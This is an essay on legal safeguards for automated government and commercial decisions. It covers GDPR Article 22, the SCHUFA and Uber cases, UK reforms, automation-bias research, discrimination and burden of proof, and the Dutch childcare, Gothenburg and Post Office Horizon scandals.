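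English law already requires a limited form of attention when a statute gives officials discretion. In *British Oxygen* (1970), a ministry refused a grant to a company that had spent more than £4 million on gas cylinders, because each cylinder cost about £20 and the ministry's policy excluded items under £25. The House of Lords upheld the refusal. Officials may follow a policy, but they must be willing to listen to anyone with something new to say, and the ministry had listened. Applying such a policy through a program with no way to raise an exception would break that rule. The rule would not help Mrs Hale, because the Act in her case gives officials no discretion over who qualifies.

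Responsibility is a weaker reason to require a human decision-maker. A program cannot apologise or lose its job, but people chose its data, purpose and cut-off, and the law can hold their organisation liable. Judge McMahon did this when she ruled that the US government was responsible for the classifications it adopted from ChatGPT. Naming a human decision-maker can also obscure who is responsible. Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they barely control, much as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash.

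Huq's approach is least satisfying on mercy. An official with the discretion to be kind can also act on her moods and prejudices, and people who know how to ask may get more kindness. An agency can write some exceptions into the rules, such as ignoring arrears, but only for hardships somebody foresaw, and mercy matters most for the rest. A sensible arrangement would let software grant claims and send anyone who pleads exceptional hardship to a person, though this is less than a right to a human decision in every case.

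Huq assesses errors by accuracy across the whole population, and machines sometimes do better on that measure. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) used New York City arrest records to simulate decisions about whom to release before trial. They estimated that an algorithm could have cut crime by released defendants by up to 24.7% without jailing more people. To do this, they had to estimate what jailed defendants would have done if judges had released them.

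Huq proposes a right to "a well-calibrated machine decision" instead of a human one. People could enforce this right in court, and it would address due process, privacy and discrimination. In statistics, a model is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often the predicted events happen. If it gives 1,000 claims a 30% chance of being false, about 300 should be false. Huq's right has to demand more than that, because when 2% of all claims are false, a program that gives everyone a score of 2% is perfectly calibrated but gives the agency no information about Mrs Hale in particular.

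Huq makes a strong case against a general right to a human decision where the task is to predict something that later events will confirm or refute. But whether arrears count as income depends on what the Act means, and someone with legal authority has to decide that before anyone can measure a program's accuracy on the question.

### Article 22 and the SCHUFA score

Article 22 of the GDPR is the closest thing in European law to a right to a human decision. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Those effects would normally include being refused a loan but not being recommended a film.

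There are three exceptions. An organisation may automate the decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can demand human intervention, give their view and contest the result. So Article 22 often gives people a right to human review rather than to a human decision. Article 22 also limits the use of sensitive data, such as health records, in these decisions.

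The word "solely" leaves a way around the rule, because an organisation can have someone sign whatever the computer produces. Another is to divide the work between two companies. The EU's Court of Justice ruled on that arrangement on 7 December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA.

A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. She asked the agency how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but kept the weights secret, and argued that the lender, not SCHUFA, had made the decision. The German court handling her case observed that a poor score led to refusal almost every time.

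The Court of Justice held that SCHUFA makes an automated decision when it produces a credit score, if the lender "draws strongly" on that score. Otherwise the loan applicant could not get a useful explanation from either company, because SCHUFA would have made no decision and the lender could not explain a calculation it had never seen.

The Court did not ban credit scores or say how strong the reliance on them must be. It left the German court to decide whether German law validly authorised the scoring, though it expressed serious doubts. A claimant must still prove that her own score was decisive, as the 2026 SCHUFA judgments show. But the Court's reasoning extends to an agency that buys fraud scores from a contractor and stops payment to nearly everyone with a high score.

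### Uber's suspended drivers

Uber and the Dutch data protection regulator dispute whether anyone was involved at all. In 2020 the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights association, complained to the CNIL, the French regulator, on behalf of more than 170 drivers. The Dutch authority took over because Uber's European headquarters are in the Netherlands. In August 2026 it fined the company €824,990,000, its third fine arising from the complaint. It had already fined Uber €10 million for failing to inform drivers and €290 million for sending their data outside the EU, according to the CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026).

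The new fine concerns events between 2018 and 2022. Uber's systems temporarily blocked drivers they flagged for suspected fraud, such as taking needless detours to raise the fare or accepting trips they didn't intend to complete. The systems also blocked drivers with low customer ratings, sometimes permanently. Blocked drivers could earn nothing through Uber. The regulator found that Uber had breached Article 22 because no human took part in these decisions, and that it had not told drivers enough about them. Uber has since stopped the violations, according to *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, a summary from the EDPB, the board that coordinates the EU's data protection regulators.

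Uber disputes the central finding. It told Reuters that its policies include human review and a chance to challenge suspensions, that fraud suspensions were usually brief, and that it had never automated a permanent deactivation, as Sterling reported in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. It also called the fine disproportionate because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure covers one year and leaves out everyone suspended for suspected fraud. The regulator based the fine on Uber's 2025 turnover rather than the number of drivers. Uber has appealed, and no court has yet ruled.

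If Uber shows that employees reviewed some cases, it will still have to show that their review was meaningful. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered Uber's claim that staff had checked several drivers' accounts before the company dismissed the drivers for fraud. The judges were not persuaded that the staff's part had been much more than symbolic, because Uber had not shown what the staff had considered or what qualified them to judge it. Individual drivers brought that case, so it does not settle the regulator's case. But it suggests that a company needs to keep evidence such as a record of what the reviewer saw and how often reviewers disagreed with the system.

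### The attempt to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, proposed to change Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify the EU's digital laws. The new text would have replaced the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a statement that such decisions are allowed under certain conditions. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, warned that automated decisions could become the default in employment, credit and access to services, with human intervention reduced to a formality.

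The member states' governments, negotiating in the Council of the EU, resisted the change. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed the apparent removal of the change from an early compromise text. In April, the Council's explanatory note *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026) described a version that keeps Article 22 as a prohibition with limited exemptions.

The contract exception applies only if the automated decision is "necessary", and European regulators have read that word narrowly. If an online lender gets 500 applications a day and ten employees could assess them, a regulator might say that the lender does not need to automate. The June draft of the governments' position, in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), still contains a recital (an explanatory passage that guides interpretation) that would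 let the lender automate the decision even if a human could also have made it. Applicants would keep their right to human review afterwards, but fewer would have a person make the initial decision.

The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the governments had agreed their position on 21 October 2026. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it. Negotiations cannot begin until the European Parliament adopts its own position, which it expects to do in February 2027, according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). The existing Article 22 applies until the two sides agree on a text.

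### The United Kingdom changes the default

Britain has already made the kind of change that EU governments resisted. When it left the EU, it kept the GDPR, including Article 22, as domestic law. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced that article with Articles 22A to 22D, which have applied since 5 February 2026.

Under Article 22A, the rules cover decisions that are significant for the person affected and involve no "meaningful human involvement". When judging whether human involvement was meaningful, an organisation must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. Article 22B keeps most of the old restrictions for decisions that use sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity. For other decisions, the organisation no longer needs one of the three EU exceptions.

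Article 22C requires safeguards for the person affected. They must receive information about the decision and be able to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Article 22D lets a minister make regulations that define meaningful human involvement or a significant effect, or that add safeguards. A minister could make the rules stricter or looser without a new Act, although Parliament must approve the regulations.

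Suppose an online shop's program refuses a customer credit because of her address and spending. In Germany, the shop must first show that an exception to her right to a human decision applies. In England, the shop may let the program decide if she can have a person review the decision. Customers in England have lost a qualified right to a human decision but kept a right to human review, so the quality of the review now matters more. Data protection law also restricts British public bodies somewhat less than before, but they still need legal authority to let a program decide.

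Organisations are waiting for detail on what "meaningful" requires. The ICO (2026), Britain's data protection regulator, consulted on draft guidance from March to May. SCHUFA's effect in Britain is also uncertain, because British courts may take account of EU rulings made since Britain left but need not follow them. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a study of AI in British public services, describes profiling as strictly the stage before decision-making. Under SCHUFA, profiling counts as the decision itself when someone else relies on it heavily enough.

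### When the machine advises and an official signs

The Article 22C safeguards no longer apply once a person takes a meaningful part in the decision, even if the software strongly influenced the result. In England, the claimant must then rely on ordinary public law. Samiul Huq argues in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (2026) that the best tool is a duty that judges developed in a dispute about schools.

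The council in Tameside, near Manchester, had agreed to replace its grammar schools, which select pupils by ability, with comprehensive schools. A new council, elected in 1976, decided to keep the grammar schools, which meant selecting pupils within a few months. Teachers threatened not to cooperate. The education minister thought the plan unreasonable and ordered the council to go back to the comprehensive scheme.

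The House of Lords ruled against the minister. Lord Diplock said that a decision-maker must ask himself the right question and take reasonable steps to get the information he needs to answer it. The minister should have asked whether any reasonable council would have gone ahead, not whether the selection would be satisfactory. He knew about the teachers' threat but had not found out whether the council could manage a reasonable selection without them.

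Later judges have kept this *Tameside* duty modest. In *Plantagenet Alliance* (2014), a challenge over the reburial of King Richard III, the High Court said that the public body decides how far to inquire. Even if more research would have been sensible, a judge intervenes only if no reasonable body could have thought it had enough information. In *Balajigari* (2019), an immigration case, the Court of Appeal added that the wider an official's discretion, the more important it is to have the relevant information.

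Samiul Huq would extend the inquiry beyond the facts of the case to the AI system used to help decide it. An official who relies substantially on an AI recommendation would need some reason to believe that the system suits the task and gives reliable results. How much she must know would depend on the statute and on how heavily she relies on the output.

An official who sees only a "high risk" banner may treat Mrs Hale's risk score of 74 as proof that her claim is dishonest. Knowing that more than three-quarters of the claims above the cut-off are honest would prevent this mistake.

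The proposal fits the purpose of the duty, since the minister in Tameside also acted on a warning without checking its significance. *Judicial Review of Public Data Gaps* likewise treats the duty as a possible way to challenge public bodies that fail to collect information about how their policies work overall. But it would be unrealistic to expect every caseworker to audit software, so the department would have to test the system and tell its staff the results.

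The main difficulty is that judges review these decisions under a lenient standard. The legal scholar Paul Craig suggests that they should review decisions more strictly when AI threatens fundamental rights. Samiul Huq thinks the existing standard is enough, because once officials depend on a system, its reliability becomes central to whether their decision is rational. Huq's approach would catch a department that had never tested its software, but a single superficial test would probably satisfy it. This makes Craig's stricter review more attractive where a mistake could send someone back to persecution.

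### Whether human review works

All these rules rest on the assumption that a person who looks at a machine's output will catch its mistakes. Automation bias is the main reason to doubt that assumption. According to *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* (2023), researchers first noticed the bias in aircraft cockpits, where crews treated automated cues as a shortcut.

Ben Green applied this research to government in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He reviewed 41 policies that call for human oversight and argued that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight expected of them. He thought the policies also do harm, because the promise of oversight makes it easier for agencies to adopt poor systems and then blame front-line staff. Newer experiments give his argument a good deal of support, with some exceptions.

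Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave (2026) gave 1,372 people reasoning puzzles that each had a tempting wrong answer, and let them consult a chatbot that the researchers had secretly set to be right or wrong. Compared with working alone, people's accuracy rose by 25 percentage points when the chatbot was right and fell by 15 points when it was wrong. Across three experiments, people accepted the chatbot's wrong answers about 73% of the time and overruled them about 20% of the time.

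Professionals can also be misled by faulty AI advice. In a trial by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues (2025), 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. The researchers gave half of the doctors advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases. Those doctors scored 73%, while the others scored 85%. All 44 doctors had taken 20 hours of AI training, which included how to judge AI output critically. The training did not prevent the errors from lowering scores, though it may have reduced their effect. The trial had no untrained group for comparison.

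Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from AI. The least experienced readers were right 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20% of the time when it was incorrect. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82% and 46%.

People who override correct outputs can undo the benefit of review. Suppose a program refuses 1,000 claims, 50 of them wrongly. A reviewer catches 20% of the wrong refusals, or 10, but also reverses 2% of the 950 correct ones, or 19. There are now 59 mistakes instead of 50. If *e* is the share of refusals that are wrong, *c* the share of those that she catches, and *o* the share of correct refusals that she overturns, review reduces the number of mistakes only if

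*c* × *e* > *o* × (1 − *e*).

With these figures she would have to catch more than 38% of the wrong refusals. Counting mistakes may be the wrong measure, however. Her 19 new mistakes cost the public £300 each, while her 10 corrections give pensioners money they are legally owed. A legislature could reasonably decide that wrongly refusing a poor pensioner is worse than wrongly paying someone else.

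Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to do better than either alone when the people were better at the task than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. This is consistent with the arithmetic and supports Aziz Huq's doubts about adding a person to an accurate system. It also means that human review is most useful where the software is weak, which is where an agency should be asking whether to use the software at all.

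Public officials may be less credulous than these results suggest. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands, including one with 1,345 civil servants. People did not follow advice from an algorithm more readily than the same advice from a human expert. The civil servants took part soon after a scandal over wrongful fraud accusations against parents claiming childcare benefits, which may have made them wary. Even officials who trust an algorithm no more than a human expert can still follow its wrong advice and refuse Mrs Hale.

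Reviewers also seem poor at noticing discrimination. Alexia Gaudeul and colleagues at the European Commission's research centre (2025) asked 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with AI advice. The professionals were as likely to follow a system that discriminated as one designed to be fair, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. In an American study by Kyra Wilson and colleagues (2025), 528 people chose between job applicants. Without AI or with unbiased AI, they picked candidates of different races at equal rates. When the AI favoured one group, they favoured the same group in up to 90% of cases.

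### What makes reviewers better

Paying people to be careful has a mixed record. Jacob Beck and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check AI suggestions in an image-labelling task and found that bonuses for good performance made no consistent difference. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, payment and immediate feedback improved people's answers, but the chatbot's mistakes still made those answers worse.

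Workload had a clearer effect. Beck's participants who had to correct mistakes as well as flag them accepted more wrong suggestions than those who only had to flag them. An official who can agree with the computer in one click, but must write a long justification for overruling it, faces the same incentive. An agency could remove that incentive by requiring reasons for both agreeing and overruling, or for neither. Beck's team also found that people who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than enthusiasts, though an agency can hardly hire reviewers on that basis.

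Making people think before they see the AI's answer also helps. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos (2021) had 199 people judge the nutritional content of meals with help from a simulated AI. Some had to make their own choice first, or wait for the suggestion, or ask for it. They followed fewer wrong suggestions than people who got the suggestion at once with an explanation, but they liked these designs less. A benefits agency could have the caseworker record her own view of Mrs Hale's income before the summary appears, but this would lose much of the time the summary was meant to save.

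Some evidence from real decisions suggests that staff are less likely to follow a wrong score when they have information of their own. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call workers use a risk score to help decide which reports of child neglect to investigate. For a time, a technical fault produced wrong scores for some families. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova (2020) found that the workers were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, although they did not know about the fault. The workers had spoken to the caller and could look at the family's records, whereas a caseworker who reads only a summary has nothing to compare it with.

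A human check can miss many errors. In Michigan's fraud cases, the state later reversed 44% of the unappealed findings that had gone to an investigator.

An agency can test the officials who review a program's recommendations by slipping files with known mistakes into the queue and counting how many they catch. It can also add correct files to see how many the reviewers wrongly change. Airports test their staff similarly, by inserting pictures of weapons into X-ray images of luggage. An agency cannot judge reviewers by how often they agree with the program, because an official who accepts 97% of its recommendations may be careless, or the program may be right 97% of the time.

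Green would go further and require this evidence before an agency could use the system. The agency would have to show that an algorithm suits the decision and that tests support its proposed form of human oversight. A democratic body would then have to approve the plan. A department could no longer cite its caseworkers as the safeguard unless it could show that they catch mistakes.

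## Equal treatment and the burden of proof

An agency can test whether a caseworker notices errors in individual files by adding known mistakes to her queue. This test does little to detect discrimination, which may become visible only when someone compares how a system treats different groups.

*Direct discrimination* means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic, such as race, sex or disability. A program that added ten points to the fraud score of every Black claimant would discriminate directly. *Indirect discrimination* happens when a rule applies to everyone but puts people who share a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage, and the organisation using the rule cannot justify it. In Great Britain, the Equality Act 2010 accepts a rule that is a proportionate way of achieving a legitimate aim. EU law has a similar test, and neither law requires proof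 that anyone meant to cause the disadvantage. A discrimination claim under the US Constitution requires proof of intent, so a claimant who can show only an unequal effect needs a statute that forbids it.

Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, intelligence artificielle et décisions algorithmiques*, a study for the Council of Europe, discusses an employer that uses software to find good employees, defined as those who are rarely late. If migrants tend to live further from work, they will be late more often because of traffic and bad public transport, and the software will mark them down even if they do the job better than their colleagues. Mrs Hale's fraud score included nine points for applying on paper. If blind pensioners use the paper form more than others do, the agency would have to justify those points, perhaps by showing that paper claims are more often false and that it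 has no less harmful way of finding the false ones.

Discrimination law covers only listed characteristics, and the list varies. Germany's equal treatment statute, for example, omits nationality. Zuiderveen Borgesius warns that AI can sort people into new categories that match no protected group, and that this may still be unfair. A program that penalises everyone who has recently moved house may be unreasonable without being discriminatory in the legal sense.

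### A tool that makes more mistakes about one group

Suppose an agency uses a fraud tool on 10,000 claimants, of whom 2,000 belong to an ethnic minority. Fraud is equally common in both groups, and the tool catches the same share of it in each.

| | Larger group | Smaller group |
|---|---|---|
| Claimants | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Fraudulent claims (2%) | 160 | 40 |
| Fraudulent claims flagged (80%) | 128 | 32 |
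| Honest claimants | 7,840 | 1,960 |
| Honest claimants flagged | 392 (5%) | 294 (15%) |
| All flags | 520 | 326 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 25% | 10% |

An honest member of the smaller group is three times as likely to face an investigation as an honest member of the larger group. About one in four flags is correct in the larger group, but only about one in ten in the smaller. The tool can produce this disparity without any data on ethnicity. It might give points for irregular earnings, which could be common among honest people in the smaller group because many of them do casual work. An agency that checked only the share of fraud the tool caught would find that it was 80% in both groups and might conclude that the tool was fair.

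The agency cannot use different fraud rates as an excuse here, because both groups have the same rate. The choice is harder when the rates differ. Suppose 4% of the smaller group's claims were fraudulent and the tool wrongly flagged 5% of honest people in both groups. Then 40% of its flags in the smaller group would be correct, compared with 25% in the larger. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed in 2017 that an imperfect tool cannot equalise all these measures at once when the underlying rates differ. The agency then has to decide which kind of equality matters most and defend its choice.

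To prove the disadvantage in the table, a claimant would need to know how many people are in each group, how many the tool flagged and what the investigations found. She would also need the results of checks on a random sample of people the tool did not flag, to estimate how much fraud it missed. She has only a letter about her own case, while the agency holds most of these records and the supplier may hold its own test results. Sometimes the agency never recorded ethnicity, so nobody has the figures.

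The flag counts alone would be a good start, because they would show that the tool flagged 6.5% of the larger group and 16.3% of the smaller. The agency might reply that the smaller group commits more fraud, but its own investigations would have found fraud by 1.6% of the people in each group. Campaign groups in Austria can probably get such counts. In *Case 6*, part of a comparison of how different countries would treat an invented fraud detector, Zußner (2026) explains that a group could ask how many nationals and non-nationals the program had flagged, even if the source code stayed secret. In France, officials can withhold documents whose release would hinder the prevention of fraud, according to Maximilien Lanna's contribution to the same comparison.

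Even good statistics may not change the result of a particular case. Cristina Fraenkel-Haeberle and Charlotte Langer, writing about Germany alongside Zußner, conclude that a man who cannot prove he was unemployed must repay his benefit even if the program selected him for checking because he was foreign. German administrative law gives no one the right to keep an unlawful payment because other people kept theirs. The 294 honest people in the smaller group may have nothing to appeal against, since an investigation that clears them leaves their benefits unchanged.

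### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority included nationality in its risk model, so it needed no stand-in such as irregular earnings. The authority pays parents an allowance towards the cost of childcare, and from 2013 it used the model to choose which applications to check. In *Algorithmic Rule*, edited by Vinge and Fjaestad (2025), the Swedish jurist Johan Hirschfeldt explains that the model was trained on earlier applications that the authority had classed as correct or incorrect. The more a new application resembled the incorrect ones, the higher its score. Whether the parent was Dutch was one of several dozen indicators. Officials were supposed to examine the high-scoring cases by hand, but the system gave them no reason for selecting a family.

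The Dutch data protection authority reported in 2020 that the tax authority had kept records of about 1.4 million Dutch citizens' second nationalities and had used nationality when looking for organised fraud. Parents had to live in the country lawfully to receive the childcare allowance, but they did not have to be Dutch, so the tax authority did not need the nationality information it was using against them.

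Being selected for a check could ruin parents because the authority often reclaimed a whole year's allowance, sometimes tens of thousands of euros, over a missed signature or a failure to pay a small part of the childcare bill. Dutch courts accepted this approach until 2019 and later reviewed their own conduct. Officials also pursued entire groups of parents on the assumption that 80% of their applications were wrong. Many victims came under suspicion through these group investigations rather than through the risk model, so the total number of victims does not measure the harm the model did.

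By 2025 nearly 70,000 parents had applied for redress and the government had recognised more than 40,000 as victims. Each recognised victim receives at least €30,000, but parents who lost more have often waited years for the rest. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021. The data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million that December for its use of nationality, and €3.7 million in 2022 over a separate blacklist of suspected fraudsters. The fines went to another part of the state, and the parents received none of the money.

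### Risk tools for Indigenous prisoners

Anyone who examined the Dutch model could see that it used nationality, but a tool can also disadvantage a group because nobody has checked whether it works for that group.

Jeffrey Ewert, who is Métis, one of Canada's Indigenous peoples, was serving life sentences for murder and attempted murder. The federal prison service used five psychological and statistical tools to estimate how dangerous he was and how likely he was to reoffend. Such estimates can affect a prisoner's security level and chance of parole. Researchers had developed and tested the tools mostly on non-Indigenous people. Ewert had been complaining since 2000 that the tools were not *validated* for Indigenous prisoners, meaning that researchers had not compared the tools' predictions with what Indigenous prisoners later did.

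In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), Canada's Supreme Court ruled 7–2 that the federal prison service had broken a statute requiring it to take all reasonable steps to keep its information about prisoners accurate. The service had known for years of concerns that its psychological and risk-assessment tools might be less accurate for Indigenous prisoners, but it kept using them without doing the research to find out. The two dissenting judges thought the statute required accurate record-keeping and did not cover the validity of a psychological test.

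Ewert lost his constitutional claims, including the one based on equality, because he had not proved that the tools overestimated the risk posed by Indigenous prisoners or led to harsher treatment. The service had failed to do the research that might have proved this. The Court declared that the service had broken the statute, but it did not ban the tools or change Ewert's sentence.

A claim that an organisation breached a duty to check can succeed where a discrimination claim fails, because the claimant has to prove only that the organisation did not check. The British duty to consider equality has the same advantage. South Wales Police breached it in *Bridges* by not finding out whether its facial recognition software was biased. But an agency can comply by doing the research, and a claimant who thinks the research is poor must again argue about evidence she does not hold.

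### Gothenburg's school places

The *burden of proof* is the rule that decides which side loses if a fact is not established. It mattered a great deal in Gothenburg, Sweden, where the city first used software to allocate school places in spring 2020. Hundreds of children received places on the wrong side of the river Göta älv, and some had journeys of about an hour. Charlotta Kronblad, a researcher whose son was among the children affected, describes what happened in Vinge and Fjaestad's book.

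Swedish law gives a child the school her parents choose unless that would deprive another child of a place near home. When the city allocates places by distance, it should measure the route a child would walk or cycle. The program measured straight lines, so it counted a school across the river as close. It also gave too little weight to parents' choices. Because it allocated all the places together, a child wrongly placed in one school could take another child's place, and the mistakes also affected families who lived nowhere near the river.

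Kronblad sued in May 2020. She asked the administrative court to review the legality of the whole process, including the code, rather than appealing against her son's placement. She wanted every child to be able to have a new decision. At that time Swedish municipalities could use software to support decisions but not to make them. The city said that officials had made the decisions, but submitted no evidence. Kronblad had repeatedly asked for the code and not received it, so she offered an analysis of the placements. The court ruled, without ever asking to see the program, that she had to disprove the city's account and had not done so.

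The city's auditors reported in March 2021 that officials had ignored warnings about the straight-line distances and had made only a few spot checks before sending out the decisions. The person formally responsible for decisions that went against parents' wishes had not seen those decisions. Kronblad sent the report to Sweden's highest administrative court, which refused to hear her appeal and gave no specific reasons. The city offered new places to 450 children whose schools were more than eight kilometres away, but many others stayed where the program had put them. Kronblad was both the claimant and the researcher, so her account is one-sided, but she quotes the judgment and the auditors support her on the main faults.

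Swedish law would have allowed the court to shift the burden of proof from her to the municipality. The same court, Förvaltningsrätten i Göteborg, set out the rule in two school placement rulings on 17 June 2024, *Mål nr 3602-24* (2024) and *Mål nr 3393-24* (2024). Citing a 2010 precedent, it said that a claimant must normally show that a municipality acted unlawfully, but that the burden can pass to the municipality, which must be able to explain the basis for its decision. Both families won. The city had told the court that it gave first priority to children with few schools nearby, but its published rules gave first priority to children with an older sibling at the school.

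These parents had an easier task than Kronblad, because the city's explanation contradicted its own rules and nobody needed the code. Their cases also concerned only their own children. One mother asked the court to place her daughter at one of two schools she named, but the court had no power to replace the city's decision with its own.

### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

Criminal courts in England and Wales start by assuming that a computer was working properly. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 previously required anyone relying on a computer document to show that the computer had been operating properly, or that any fault had not affected the document. The Law Commission recommended repeal in 1997, partly because it thought that most computer errors are either obvious or caused by someone typing in the wrong data. Parliament repealed the section,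 and since 2000 the courts have applied this common law presumption instead.

A defendant can rebut the presumption that software was working correctly. According to the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), if she shows that the software may not have been working correctly, the side relying on it has to prove that it was. But Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* points out that she is unlikely to find the necessary evidence without access to the system.

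The Post Office's Horizon system, which Fujitsu supplied, kept the accounts of branches run by self-employed subpostmasters. From 1999 it sometimes reported that money was missing when none was. The Post Office demanded that subpostmasters make up the shortfalls, and it prosecuted hundreds for theft, fraud or false accounting. Seema Misra, whose branch seemed to be short of about £74,000, went to prison in 2010 while pregnant. Her defence had asked repeatedly for Horizon data and received only part of it. In 2019 a High Court judge found that bugs in Horizon had caused false shortfalls. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, including Misra's, and Parliament quashed hundreds more by statute in 2024.

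The presumption's role in these convictions is less certain than campaigners sometimes imply. A journalist writing in Post Office Scandal's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers* knows of no case in which anyone quoted the presumption against a subpostmaster. According to the technology news site DIGIT, the government blames deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, and thinks a different presumption could not protect people from a party that misleads the court. This is a fair point about dishonesty, but the presumption affects a trial even if nobody mentions it, because prosecutors know they need not prepare evidence that the system works. If the Post Office had needed such evidence, someone would have had to vouch for Horizon despite the known faults on file.

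Restoring the old section 69 might achieve less than its supporters hope. In *Shephard* (1993), the House of Lords allowed a store detective who was familiar with the shop's tills to give the required evidence that they were working. A Post Office manager could probably have given the same evidence about Horizon in good faith.

Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, proposed restoring it in February 2026. She argued that the presumption in effect reverses the criminal burden of proof in some cases, according to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026). She withdrew that amendment, and in March she withdrew another that would have abolished the presumption and let courts test reliability whenever someone reasonably challenged it. According to Parallel Parliament's record of the March debate, Lord Arbuthnot, a long-standing campaigner for the subpostmasters, had left a meeting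 with the minister believing that she preferred to change the rules of criminal procedure. He was willing to give her the benefit of the doubt, but complained that this would leave the "absurdity" of the presumption in place.

In May the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, which writes those rules, approved a draft for ministers to discuss with the peers (*Meeting on Friday 1st May, 2026*, 2026). The draft is meant to make prosecutors comply with two existing sections of the Criminal Justice Act 2003. One of them requires proof that information a person supplied to a machine was accurate. That would help a defendant if a clerk had typed a payment twice, but not if the program had counted it twice. In June the committee noted that its rules cannot determine whether expert evidence is admissible, because that is a matter for the common law (Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, 2026). The presumption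 is also common law, so abolishing it would probably take an Act or a ruling from a senior court.

### Shifting the burden, disclosure and experts

Discrimination law has dealt for decades with disputes in which one side knows more than the other. In the EU and Great Britain, a claimant must first prove facts from which a court could infer discrimination. The burden of proof then moves to the other side, which loses unless it proves that it did not discriminate.

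The EU's Court of Justice applied this idea to an opaque pay system in *Danfoss* (1989). A Danish employer paid individual supplements that its workers could not trace to any criterion, and men earned on average 6.85% more than women in the same pay grade. The Court held that if a pay system is wholly opaque and a woman shows that women earn less than men on average across a fairly large number of employees, the employer must prove that the system does not discriminate. The same reasoning suits a fraud tool that flags 16.3% of one group and 6.5% of another.

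Dutch parents have benefited from a similar rule. In 2022 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, whose rulings are not binding, found that the tax authority had selected parents of foreign origin for checks more often than other parents. The institute presumed discrimination on that basis, so in an individual complaint the tax authority has to prove that it treated the parent fairly.

Other areas of law go further. EU payments law requires a bank to prove that a disputed payment was properly authenticated and that no technical breakdown affected it, because the bank runs the system. In China, the administration bears the burden of proof when someone challenges its decision in court, and Xixin Wang, writing alongside Zußner, thinks it would have to disclose a fraud detector's parameters to meet that burden. But campaign groups there cannot bring such a case, so an affected person has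 to be willing to sue.

Kronblad would reverse the burden of proof in cases about algorithms generally. One objection is that this invites weak claims. Anyone unhappy with a decision could make an agency prove, at public expense, that its software works, and some agencies would settle bad claims to avoid the cost. Computers also produce evidence in a huge number of criminal trials, and the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee warned that having to establish each time that the computer was working could have severe consequences. For example, someone would have to vouch for the software behind every routine driving prosecution.

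*Use of evidence generated by software* (2025), by CILEX, the professional body for legal executives, replies that lawyers would soon settle on the evidence that courts expect and the cost would fall. Arbuthnot cited a letter from the minister describing stricter rules in France, Germany and India, and said those countries' criminal courts had not ground to a halt. He offered no figures on cost or delay, so the comparison shows only that stricter rules are possible.

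A better answer is to shift the burden of proof only in certain cases. The Ministry of Justice suggested limiting any reform to evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts, and excluding what a device merely records, such as text messages, photographs and breathalyser readouts. In the US, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2025) proposed a related distinction in draft Rule 707. Machine output offered without an expert would have to meet the reliability standard for expert testimony if a person giving the same evidence would, but the rule would not apply to simple scientific instruments. After more than 70 written comments, the committee (2026) put the draft on its May agenda to consider whether to revise it.

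In discrimination cases, the court can ask the claimant to show a difference that chance is unlikely to explain. If a tool flags 6.5% of people regardless of group, it will flag three or more members of a group of 20 about one time in seven. A claimant with only those figures should not be able to shift the burden of proof. In the invented example, the groups have 2,000 and 8,000 members, so chance could not plausibly produce the gap.

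Yet the claimant cannot reach that threshold without the agency's counts, so shifting the burden works badly without *compulsory disclosure*, an order to hand over relevant evidence. Disclosure also discourages weak claims, because someone who sees that the tool flags both groups equally has less reason to sue. But disclosure relies on the holder of the evidence to search honestly, and the Post Office did not disclose what it should have. A party that bears the burden of proof has less to gain by hiding documents, because gaps in the evidence count against it.

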